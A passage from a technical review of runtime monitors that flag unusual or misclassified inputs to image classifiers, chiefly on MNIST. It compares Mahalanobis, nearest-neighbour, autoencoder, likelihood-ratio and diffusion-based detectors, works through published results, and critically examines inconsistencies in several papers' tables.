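Suppose both neurons have a mean activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the digit 3, with a correlation of 0.9, so they are usually high or low together. An image with activations of 6.5 and 3.5 is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on each neuron, so both count as votes to accept it. But the difference between the two activations has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.45 on normal images, so this image's difference of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean.

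The Mahalanobis distance takes these relationships into account. Lee and colleagues used it in 2018 to detect unusual inputs from a network's activations, and Hashemi and colleagues suggest it as a natural next step for their monitor. For an image with activations x, it is

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

Here μ is the list of mean activations for a class. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each neuron varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse makes a deviation count for more in directions in which normal images rarely differ. With one neuron, M is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean. With two neurons that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, deviations a and b from the means give

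$$M^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

For the image above, a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and ρ = 0.9, so M² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 45 and M is about 6.7. The table adds two images for comparison. The threshold here is 2.45, because 95% of normal images have a distance below that when the two neurons' activations follow a joint bell curve.

| Activations | Separate intervals | Mahalanobis distance | Verdict at 2.45 |
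|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 and 3.5 | both in range | 6.7 | reject |
| 6.5 and 6.5 | both in range | 1.5 | accept |
| 7.1 and 7.1 | both out of range | 2.2 | accept |

In a Gaussian monitor, both neurons' votes go against the last image, although the second adds little new evidence because when one neuron is high, the other usually is too. Ignoring this correlation can therefore cause false alarms as well as misses.

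The distance also uses the size of each deviation, which the vote discards. If the neurons are uncorrelated, M² is the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. One neuron 20 standard deviations from its mean adds 400 and will normally trigger an alarm by itself.

However, the developer has to estimate many more numbers. For 40 neurons, Σ contains 40 variances and 780 covariances, and for 320 neurons, more than 51,000 numbers. If one neuron is off for every image of a digit, its variance is zero and Σ has no inverse, so the developer has to drop the neuron or adjust the matrix. Hashemi and colleagues suggest fitting joint distributions to small groups of neurons and combining the groups' results by vote.

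### Distance to the nearest training images

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that a class forms one cloud around its mean, which is a poor assumption for a digit with two common forms. Suppose six training images of 7s give a neuron values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 8.8, 9.0 and 9.2. The mean is 5, so a new image with a value of 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though it is 3.8 from the nearest training image. An image with a value of 1.1 is almost one standard deviation from the mean but only 0.1 from the nearest training image.

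A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the training activations and measures the distance from a new image's activations to the closest stored ones. It assumes nothing about the shape of the class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) compares this approach with the Mahalanobis distance and describes how to precompute the activations and use a fast search library. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, average the distances to the K nearest training images, whatever their class, and treat a large average as a sign that the image is unusual.

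A monitor that stores the activations of every training image needs much more memory than one that stores only summary statistics. For a layer with 40 neurons and 60,000 training images, it keeps 2.4 million numbers. The Gaussian monitor keeps 800, or 80 per digit, and a Mahalanobis monitor with a separate covariance matrix for each digit keeps 8,600. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), a study of autonomous driving, used the Mahalanobis distance because a program can calculate the mean and covariance in advance and doesn't have to go through every stored activation for each input.

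### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses the labels of the nearest training images rather than their distances. A normal 3 should have other 3s as neighbours at every layer. If the neighbours at some layers are mostly 8s or 5s, the training data gives little support for calling the image a 3.

The method works as follows.

1. Run the new image through the network and record the output of every layer.
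2. At each layer, find the 75 training images with the most similar outputs.
3. For each possible digit, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for 750 normal digits set aside for calibration. The share of them whose count is at least as high is the support for that digit.
5. Choose the digit with the most support. Its support is the "credibility" of the answer.

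Suppose the network has four layers, so the image has 300 neighbours, and 270 of them are 3s. The count for 3 is then 30. If 45 of the 750 calibration digits have a count of 30 or more for their true labels, the credibility of 3 is 45/750, or 6%.

This scale makes the threshold easy to choose. A new normal digit is no more likely to have an extreme count than a calibration digit, so rejecting answers with a credibility below 5% should reject at most about 5% of normal digits. This limit holds only while normal inputs keep coming from the same source as the calibration digits, and it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any particular share of unusual inputs.

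The procedure also predicts its own label, which may differ from the network's. Its accuracy on MNIST was 99.1%, almost the same as the network's 99.2%. Papernot and McDaniel also used it to search for test images that had high credibility under a different label, and found some with wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a 4 labelled as a 9.

For unusual images, they used notMNIST and MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees.

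| Unusual images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| notMNIST | 6% | 33% |
| Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |

The two columns have different scales, so the lower average does not show that credibility detects more unusual inputs. On ordinary digits, softmax confidence was almost always above 80%, while credibility is spread over the whole range by design. Comparing them properly would require both detection rates at the same false alarm rate, which the averages don't provide. The softmax figures are far lower than in the test by Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose network had a mean confidence of 92% on notMNIST.

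Adversarial examples were a harder test. With a quick attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.25, accuracy on MNIST was 27.1% for the network alone and 54.9% with the neighbours. With a slower attack of many small steps, accuracy fell to 0.7% and 16.8%. Most of the remaining wrong answers had low credibility, so a monitor could have rejected them.

Papernot and McDaniel then designed an attack against their own method. It changes an image until the network's first-layer output resembles the output for a training image from another class. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, it succeeded on 19.6% of the MNIST inputs, though many of the altered digits had become ambiguous to people too.

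### Later tests on MNIST

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018), a software testing paper, defines a different nearest-neighbour score. It divides the distance from the new image to the nearest training image of the predicted class by the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. If the distances are 2 and 8, the score is 0.25. If the second distance is only 2.5, the score rises to 0.8, because the new image is then far from its predicted class relative to the gap between classes.

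In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021), Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella tested this ratio on 100 MNIST networks that had the same design but were trained separately. They also tested a density score, which estimates how common activations like the new image's were in training. The unusual inputs were adversarial digits and digits with realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast.

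| Score | Mean AUROC, adversarial digits | Mean AUROC, corrupted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of distances | 0.971 | 0.835 |
| Density | 0.924 | 0.779 |

The test counts every corrupted digit as unusual, even if the network still reads it correctly, so some of the misses may be harmless.

Across the 100 trained networks, the AUROC of the density score on adversarial digits ranged from 0.882 to 0.963. A difference of a few hundredths between two monitors, each tested on its own network, might therefore come only from the random starting weights. The choice of layer can matter even more. Weiss and colleagues cite earlier results in which the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.82 when the same score was computed from another layer.

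They also made the search faster. Scoring the 10,000 MNIST test images with the ratio took 4 minutes and 44 seconds on a laptop with the original program, and 13 seconds with theirs. Keeping only a third of the training images lowered the AUROC on adversarial digits by less than 1% with two of their three selection methods, one of which was random.

Two other papers compared the distances with softmax confidence on MNIST. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (2021) used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, while Kuan and Mueller used two much larger classifiers, ResNet-50 and Swin Transformer. The table gives the AUROC.

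| Network | Unusual images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | KMNIST | 0.932 | 0.965 | not tested |
| LeNet-5 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.941 | not tested |
| ResNet-50 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50 | Roman numerals | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Swin Transformer | Fashion-MNIST | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Swin Transformer | Roman numerals | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

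Both distances beat softmax confidence in every row where they appear. On LeNet-5, however, the Mahalanobis monitor detected only 63.3% of clothing pictures at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence and 58.5% for ODIN. The number of neighbours, K, hardly mattered on the larger networks. Changing it from 5 to 100 lowered the AUROC for clothing by no more than 0.0002.

The results for the larger networks are too close to perfect to show which distance is better. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn that improvements are no longer valuable once scores on a benchmark exceed 99%. *OpenOOD*, their collection of benchmarks and detection methods, includes a harder MNIST test. The network learns six digits and has to recognize the other four as unknown, and the score is averaged over five ways of dividing the digits.

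A distance that works well on digits can do worse on other kinds of images. When Kuan and Mueller trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 photographs as the unusual images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.786 for softmax confidence and 0.804 for nearest neighbours. *MahaVar* (2026) refines the Mahalanobis distance for photographs with a score that uses both the distance to the nearest class and how much an image's distances to the various classes differ. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this score had the highest AUROC on four of five sets of unusual images and was slightly behind an earlier variant, Mahalanobis++, on textures.

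### Gaussian intervals within clusters

In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combine the vote with the box monitor's clusters. They split each class's activations into clusters with k-means and calculate a separate set of Gaussian intervals for each cluster. The monitor compares a new image's activations with the clusters whose centres are closest, and each neuron votes on whether its activation fits.

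In the earlier example of the 7s, a single interval would run from about −3 to 13 and accept a value of 5. With two clusters, the intervals would be about 0.7 to 1.3 and 8.7 to 9.3, so a value of 5 would fall outside both and count as a vote against the image. Clustering thus recovers some of the information about combinations of values that separate intervals lose.

The 2024 tests used CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, not MNIST. They also measured error detection, so the experimenters removed any unusual image that the network got right. They set each threshold so that 90% of correctly classified normal images would pass. The table shows the share of errors that monitors on the last hidden layer detected in the CIFAR-10 tests.

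| Misclassified images | Gaussian intervals, no clusters | Gaussian intervals, three clusters | Mahalanobis, no clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 5.2% | 21.7% | 24.2% |
| Traffic signs | 19% | 39% | 57% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 1.6% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Altered contrast | 12.0% | 32.4% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3% | 20% | 25% |

Clusters helped the Gaussian intervals on every set. This weakens the 2021 conclusion that relationships between neurons matter less than outliers, but the intervals started from a very low detection rate. Without clusters, they detected less than 10% of errors on three of these five sets, which is worse than random alarms on 10% of images would do. Votes are whole numbers, so the actual false alarm rate may have been below 10%, which would explain part of the shortfall.

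The Mahalanobis distance, which already accounts for the correlations, detected more than the clustered intervals on six of the paper's eleven sets and less on the other five. The Mahalanobis distance performed worse with clustering. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, its detection rate fell from 24.2% to 20.1% with two clusters and to 16.2% with three. This may be because each cluster has fewer images for estimating a full covariance matrix.

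The paper also compares the clustered intervals with a setup close to the 2021 monitor, which used the layer before the last hidden one. Clustering improved detection by 9 to 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, detection rose from 41.1% to 49.9% for errors on ordinary images and from 49.1% to 62.8% for Chinese signs.

Hashemi and colleagues also tried recording each neuron's weighted sum before ReLU, which keeps negative values instead of replacing them with zero. For the last hidden layer, the best clustered monitor built from these sums detected 21.7% of errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while the best one built from the activations after ReLU detected 1.6%. For the layer before it, the figures were 11.8% and 3.3%. A bell curve may fit the sums better because they don't pile up at zero. The 2021 monitor used activations on MNIST, and it would be easy to test whether using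 the sums helps there too.

The monitor can also track only some of the neurons. When it tracked only the quarter with the most influence on the class score, the detection rate on ordinary images fell from 21.7% to 19.6%.

### A monitor trained on the spectrum of activations

All the monitors so far compare an image's activations with stored examples of normal ones. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, instead trains a second network to recognize the internal signs of a wrong answer. This method is another form of error detection, tested only on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier.

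The method treats the activations at five points in the classifier as signals, like sound recordings. At each point it calculates 112 numbers that describe the signal's frequencies (using a Fourier transform), its patterns at several scales (using wavelets), and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network processes the five sets of numbers in order and estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong. The network learns first from misclassified images, then from rotated, shifted or noisy ones, and finally from adversarial examples.

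Arunan J proposes that the frequencies change more from layer to layer when the classifier is about to make an error. The difference was real but tiny. The average change was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for right ones, with a spread of about 1 in both groups. If both groups follow bell curves, this measure alone has an AUROC of about 0.54, so nearly all of the monitor's performance must come from other features.

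The full monitor had an average AUROC of 0.79 over three training runs, but the individual results were 0.500 (no better than chance), 0.909 and 0.962. In the run that scored 0.909, removing the Fourier features raised the AUROC to 0.958, so the experiment gives no evidence that these features, which motivated the method, improve detection.

The comparison with other monitors is hard to trust. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.505, and the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing, at 0.327. Softmax confidence is usually a good guide to ordinary errors, and had an AUROC of 0.97 on Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network. Arunan J attributes the low scores to the difficulty of finding errors among images from the same source, but the MNIST test involved the same task. The misclassified images for training and testing both came from the CIFAR-10 validation set, and Arunan J doesn't explain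 how they were kept separate.

A preliminary test with the shallower ResNet-18 gave an AUROC of only 0.519, and Arunan J suggests the method needs a deep network. The MNIST network shared by the pattern, box and Gaussian monitors is even shallower.

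## Checking the image itself with a second model

A classifier may discard the features that make an image unusual before they reach its last hidden layer, so a monitor that reads only that layer can't detect them. A second model that works directly on the pixels avoids this problem. The developer trains it on the same digits as the classifier, usually without their labels. Some of these models reconstruct the image and measure the error in the reconstruction, while others estimate how probable the image is.

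### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. The first half, the encoder, compresses the 784 pixels into a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that list. A list of 8 or 16 numbers can't describe every possible image, so training favours whatever digits have in common, and a shirt should come out badly. If x̂ is the rebuilt version of an image x with n pixels, the monitor's score is the reconstruction error

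$$L(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when the error is above a threshold.

*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) adds a picture of a shoe to the 10,000 MNIST test digits. An autoencoder trained on digits gives the shoe an error of 0.062, the highest of all 10,001 images. In *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, Bui and Marks (2020) ran an autoencoder beside an MNIST classifier as a monitor and tested it on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared pixel errors, which ranges from 0 to 28. The average was about 2.4 for digits and 7.9 for clothing. The shoe would score about 7.0 on this scale. Bui and Marks published their detection results only as curves, and the two averages don't show how much the groups overlap.

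### When the copy is too good

Unknown digits are a harder test than clothing. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained a separate autoencoder on each digit and used the other nine digits as the unusual inputs. The table gives the share of ordinary digits that the monitor rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unusual ones. Denouden and colleagues don't state which group they count as positive, but their precision figures make sense only if it is the unusual digits, so the table assumes this.

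| Digit used for training | Numbers in the bottleneck | False alarm rate, reconstruction error | False alarm rate, error plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 47.4% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 72.3% | 41.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 27.2% | 65.6% |
| 6 | 8 | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| 7 | 4 | 39.3% | 20.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 99.8% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 8 | 50.6% | 26.3% |

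Reconstruction error worked very well for 0 and 1, but for 8 the monitor could catch 95% of the other digits only by rejecting practically every 8. Even these figures are favourable, because Denouden and colleagues chose the bottleneck size that gave the best results for reconstruction error on each digit. With 16 or more numbers in the bottleneck, the autoencoder for 2 had a false alarm rate of 100%, so at least one in twenty of the other digits had a smaller error than practically every 2. Many of them may have been 1s, since a single stroke is easy to reconstruct.

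The error fails in this way because an autoencoder learns a rule for copying that may also work for inputs outside the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can rebuild some inputs perfectly however far they are from the training data. For example, if every training point is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1, the encoder can store the average of the pair and the decoder can output it twice. The point (50, 50) then has an error of 0, while (0.4, 0.6) comes back as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.01. The monitor would rank the distant point as more normal. Pixels can't take a value of 50, but the same problem occurs within their limits. With an autoencoder trained on zeros, Denouden and colleagues found other digits with a smaller error than 48% of the real zeros.

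A narrower bottleneck limits what the autoencoder can copy but also blurs ordinary digits. Denouden and colleagues instead score each image by its reconstruction error plus the Mahalanobis distance between its bottleneck numbers and their average over the training images. They divide each term by its standard deviation on normal validation images so that neither dominates. In the two-number example, the distant point would get a high score because it is far from the stored average of 50. The combined score lowered the false alarm rate for eight of the ten digits but more than doubled it for the digit 5. Bouman and Heskes doubt that this fix is reliable, because an unusual input's bottleneck numbers can also be close to those of normal inputs.

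An autoencoder for a real digit classifier has to cover all ten classes. *ARES* (2022) reports that copying error differs widely between digit classes for an autoencoder trained on all of MNIST. With a single threshold, most false alarms would therefore fall on the digits that are hard to copy. The paper instead compares an image's error with the errors of the training images nearest to it in the bottleneck.

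### A decoder attached to the classifier

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector that uses image reconstruction in the same 2016 paper as the softmax baseline. They use the classifier's own hidden layers as the encoder and attach a decoder that reconstructs the input image. The developer trains the classifier and decoder together on normal digits and then freezes them. Next, the developer trains a small additional network to tell clean training digits from ones that have been blurred, rotated or covered with noise. Its inputs are the squared differences between the image and its reconstruction, together with the softmax values.

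On MNIST, this detector's AUROC rounded to 1.00 on all five sets of unusual images, compared with an average of 0.93 for softmax confidence on the same network. The Gaussian noise result is weaker evidence because the detector had trained on digits with Gaussian noise. On typeface characters, a fairer test, the detector's AUROC was 1.00, compared with 0.87 for softmax confidence. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the copy from the effects of the softmax values and examples of abnormal images that the detector also uses.

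Sharing layers also saves computation. *Symbiotic Hybrid Neural Network Watchdog For Outlier Detection* (2021) found that an attached autoencoder performed better than a separate one. But the developer has to train the classifier and the decoder together, so this version doesn't suit a classifier that someone else has already trained.

### Models that rate digits as more probable than clothes

A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over images by adjusting it to make the training images as probable as possible. The density it assigns to an image is that image's likelihood. The obvious monitor rejects images with low likelihood.

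Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this rule can fail completely. They trained Glow, a generative model whose density can be calculated exactly, on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and used MNIST digits as the unusual inputs, the reverse of their role in the tests above. The results are in bits per pixel, −log₂ p(x)/784, where a lower number means a more probable image.

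| Images | Average bits per pixel |
|---|---|
| Clothing used for training | 2.902 |
| New clothing | 2.958 |
| MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The gap between new clothing images and digits is 1.125 bits per pixel, or 882 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical digit a density about 2⁸⁸² times that of a typical clothing image, although it had not been trained on digits. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same reversal.

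Nalisnick and colleagues explain the higher likelihood by how much the images vary. For a simplified version of Glow, they calculate approximately that if two datasets have the same average image, the one with less variation gets the higher likelihood. They checked this on colour photographs and images of house numbers, which vary less, and describe the house numbers as "inside of" the photographs. Plain images get the highest likelihood. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits per dimension for new photographs but only 0.589 for an image of one constant colour, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

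The large number of pixels makes the effect extreme. Points drawn from a bell curve in 784 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, nearly always lie about 28 units from the centre, because 784 squared deviations of about 1 add up to about 28². The density at the centre is e³⁹² times higher than at that distance. Points from a dataset with half the spread would lie about 14 units out and get a density e²⁹⁴ times that of typical draws, but the bell curve would practically never produce such points. An image's density is therefore a poor measure of how often similar images occur, because the region near the centre has so little volume.

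*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes this explanation for digits and clothes. It shows that a linear rule can separate the two datasets perfectly, which counts against the idea that the digits lie inside the clothing data. The paper links the reversal to models built from convolutional networks and coupling layers (the building blocks of Glow) and finds the reversal less severe in some newer models. An ordinary Gaussian distribution with a full covariance matrix was highly competitive with the generative models.

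Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, link high likelihoods to black backgrounds. They used PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so an image's log-likelihood is the sum of its pixels' log-likelihoods. Black pixels next to other black pixels are easy to predict, so they lower the sum only slightly. An image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly 1s among the digits and sandals among the clothes, both of which leave much of the image black.

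### Cancelling the background with a likelihood ratio

Ren and colleagues correct for the background with a second generative model.

1. Train a PixelCNN++ model on the normal images, here the clothing.
2. Copy the training images and replace each pixel, with probability μ, by a random value. This destroys the shapes but keeps general properties such as the amount of black. The best μ was 0.3 in most runs.
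3. Train a second model of the same design on the damaged copies, optionally with a penalty on large weights. This is the background model.
4. For a new image, subtract the second model's log-likelihood from the first's:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

5. Raise an alarm if the result is below a threshold.

In this invented example, two models score an image of a piece of clothing and an image of a digit. Both models give each black pixel a log-probability of −0.1. The second model gives every other pixel −4. The first model has learned what clothes look like, so it gives the clothing's non-black pixels −3 and the digit's −4.

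| | Clothing | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | 400 | 630 |
| Other pixels | 384 | 154 |
| Log-likelihood, first model | −1,192 | −679 |
| Log-likelihood, background model | −1,576 | −679 |
| Difference | 384 | 0 |

The first model alone rates the digit as far more probable than the clothing. After the subtraction, the black pixels cancel and the clothing gets the higher score. The real scores were similar, with digits concentrated near zero and clothes mostly above it.

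In one run, the AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.091 with the plain likelihood to 0.996 with the ratio. An AUROC of 0.091 means that the likelihood separated the two groups well but in the wrong order. Raising alarms on high likelihoods instead would have given an AUROC of 0.909, but a developer can't know in advance whether unusual inputs will have higher or lower likelihoods than normal ones. Ren and colleagues also report averages over ten training runs and compare them with results from monitors that use a clothing classifier.

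| Monitor | Mean AUROC, digits as unusual inputs |
|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.089 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.734 |
| ODIN | 0.752 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 |
| Likelihood ratio, damaged copies only | 0.973 |
| Likelihood ratio with weight penalty | 0.994 |

The ratio is less dependable than the last row suggests. Ren and colleagues chose μ and the penalty using notMNIST typeface characters as sample unusual images. On those characters, the best setting they tried reached an AUROC of only 0.798, and the worst reached 0.358. When they chose the settings using clothing images with 2% of the pixels changed instead of real unusual images, the AUROC on digits was 0.958.

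None of these figures comes from a model trained on digits, which a monitor for a digit classifier would need. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that Glow, after 80 passes through MNIST's training data, reached AUROCs of 0.9995 for clothing, 0.9997 for KMNIST and 1.0000 for Omniglot. The method fits part of its score on MNIST's test images, which may inflate the results. Images from these three other datasets are also an easier test than digits left out of training.

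### Diffusion models and the cost of a second model

Recent work often uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) treats one as an autoencoder with an adjustable bottleneck. The monitor adds noise to the image at several strengths, has the model clean each version, and compares the results with the original. Adding more noise narrows the bottleneck because it leaves less of the image to copy, so the developer doesn't have to fix one bottleneck size before training. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (2023), Liu, Zhou and colleagues corrupt the image, have the model restore it, and measure how far the result is from the original. The model pulls the image towards its training data, so an unusual image should change more.

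*DUO* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.897 for its diffusion monitor over twelve pairs of datasets, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method. Its normal images are faces, colour photographs and house numbers, so the gain may not carry over to MNIST's handwritten digits. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses MNIST, but as unusual inputs for models trained on photographs.

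An autoencoder adds one pass through a second network for each image. The likelihood ratio takes twice as long as a single generative model because two models score the image. Diffusion models can require much more computation. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) estimates each likelihood from 20 random samples, a number chosen to balance accuracy against running time. More samples improved detection. *DUO* can run its evaluations in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. A box monitor on the small MNIST network needs only a few hundred comparisons, using numbers the classifier has already computed.

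### The same verdict for every classifier

The score from Bui and Marks's monitor doesn't depend on the network's output, although they describe the monitor as a tool for determining whether that output is valid. Suppose one classifier labels a smudged digit as a 4 and another labels it as a 9. At most one is right, but a separate autoencoder or generative model gives the image the same score in both cases. It may copy the digit well, because smudged 4s and 9s are common in the training set, and so accept a wrong label. It may also reject a noisy 3 that the classifier labels correctly.

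Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this mismatch in a test on speech, using the same kind of attached detector. Background noise barely affected the classifier, whose error rate rose from 29.69% on clean recordings to 30.43% on noisy ones. The detector still separated noisy recordings from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for softmax confidence. The classifier was correct on about 70% of the noisy recordings, so a monitor that rejects nearly all of them discards many correct answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel count this sensitivity as an advantage, because a developer may want to know that the inputs have changed even when the classifier's accuracy has barely dropped. A test that judges monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions would count alarms on correctly classified recordings as false.

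## Nineteen monitors compared on one MNIST network

Most of the experiments so far used a network trained for that experiment, and the network alone can change a monitor's AUROC by more than 0.1. Azeem and colleagues removed this difference by running nineteen monitors on the same MNIST network with the same unusual images. The network is fully connected, so it is not the convolutional network that the pattern, box and Gaussian monitors shared. It is probably the one with three layers of 100 neurons, the only fully connected MNIST network they describe.

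### How Monitizer builds and tunes a monitor

The comparison uses Monitizer, the paper's own open-source tool. A user supplies a trained network and its normal images, and the tool builds the monitors, tests them and reports the results. The paper gives the total number of monitors in the library as 19 but lists 20. The AUROC comparison covers all of them except the box monitor.

Many of the monitors are already familiar: softmax confidence, temperature scaling, ODIN, energy, MaxLogit, Gaussian intervals, nearest neighbours, and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance. The others work as follows.

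- Entropy measures how evenly the softmax values are spread over the classes.
- KL Matching compares the softmax values with the typical ones for each class.
- ReAct caps large activations, DICE removes some of the last layer's weights, and ASH (in three variants) removes some of the activations. Each then usually computes the energy.
- GradNorm uses the size of the gradients at the network's weights.
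- SHE compares the activations with a stored pattern for the predicted class.
- ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the activations lie outside the directions in which training images usually vary.

The tool's unusual images also include photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). Azeem and colleagues call these an "unseen environment" because they show known digits in a new setting.

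A monitor in the library starts as a template with unset parameters, such as its threshold or the layer it reads. The user sets a goal, for example to catch as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of normal ones. The tool tries different parameter values, measures each candidate on validation images of the chosen kind, and keeps the best. It can choose values at random, search a grid, or use gradient descent. The final test uses different images of the same kind.

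A user can also set several goals and weight them. Azeem and colleagues tuned the energy monitor to catch both CIFAR-10 photographs and KMNIST characters. Every choice of weights led to the same monitor, except that giving CIFAR-10 all the weight produced one that accepted more digits but caught fewer KMNIST characters. Their runs on MNIST took between 105 and 2,198 seconds.

Tuning for a stated goal suits a developer who knows which kinds of input to expect, such as an engineer whose radar gives noisy data in bad weather. It gives no assurance about other kinds of input, because the search doesn't include them.

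### The AUROC table

For the AUROC comparison, Azeem and colleagues left each monitor at its default settings and computed the AUROC by varying the threshold. The table shows seven of the nineteen monitors.

| Unusual images | GradNorm | Softmax confidence | Energy | MaxLogit | Nearest neighbours | Gaussian intervals | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
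| Increased contrast | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Inverted digits | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotated digits | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| KMNIST | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

They conclude that there is "barely any common behavior among the monitors" and that users have to choose one for the kind of input that matters to them. For example, GradNorm is the best of the nineteen on Gaussian noise and the worst on inverted digits.

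Some of these figures are hard to believe. An AUROC of 0.10 means the nearest-neighbour monitor rated the Japanese character as more normal than the digit in 90% of character-digit pairs. Yet in Kuan and Mueller's tests, the same kind of monitor separated clothing and Roman numerals from digits almost perfectly.

### Columns that mirror each other

The energy and MaxLogit columns look like the same score read in opposite directions. Reversing a score changes its AUROC from a to 1 − a, and the two columns add up to 1 on noise (0.65 and 0.35), contrast (0.41 and 0.59), inverted digits (0.21 and 0.79), rotated digits (0.61 and 0.39) and KMNIST (0.82 and 0.18). Across the twelve kinds of unusual image in the appendix's full table, they add up to 1.00 on eleven and 0.99 on the twelfth, where rounding could account for the difference.

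The two scores should give nearly equal results, not opposite ones, because the largest logit is always close to the negative of the energy. The software probably applied one of the scores in the wrong direction. This is an inference from the printed numbers, which Azeem and colleagues do not discuss.

A second experiment in the same paper indicates which column is wrong. There, a tuned energy monitor caught 31% of KMNIST characters at a false alarm rate of 3.27%. A monitor's detection rate can't fall as its threshold becomes stricter, so a monitor that detects a share D at a false alarm rate F detects at least D at every higher false alarm rate. The area under its curve is therefore at least

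$$\mathrm{AUROC} \ge D\,(1 - F)$$

For energy on KMNIST this gives 0.31 × 0.967, or 0.30. If both experiments used the same network and the same version of the score, energy's true AUROC can't be 0.18, so 0.82 is correct and MaxLogit's 0.18 is reversed.

The same calculation shows a problem in the Gaussian column. The tuned Gaussian monitor caught all the inverted digits at a false alarm rate of 28.87%, so its AUROC on them should be at least 0.71, but the table gives 0. On KMNIST it caught 91%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.65, but the table gives 0.16. Subtracting the printed values from 1 gives 1.00 and 0.84, which both satisfy the bounds. This is not certain, because tuning may have changed more than the threshold. According to Monitizer's documentation, the Gaussian monitor has no threshold and provides no scores, so the AUROC must come from a modified version, possibly the "gauss-one"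 variant listed in Monitizer's source code.

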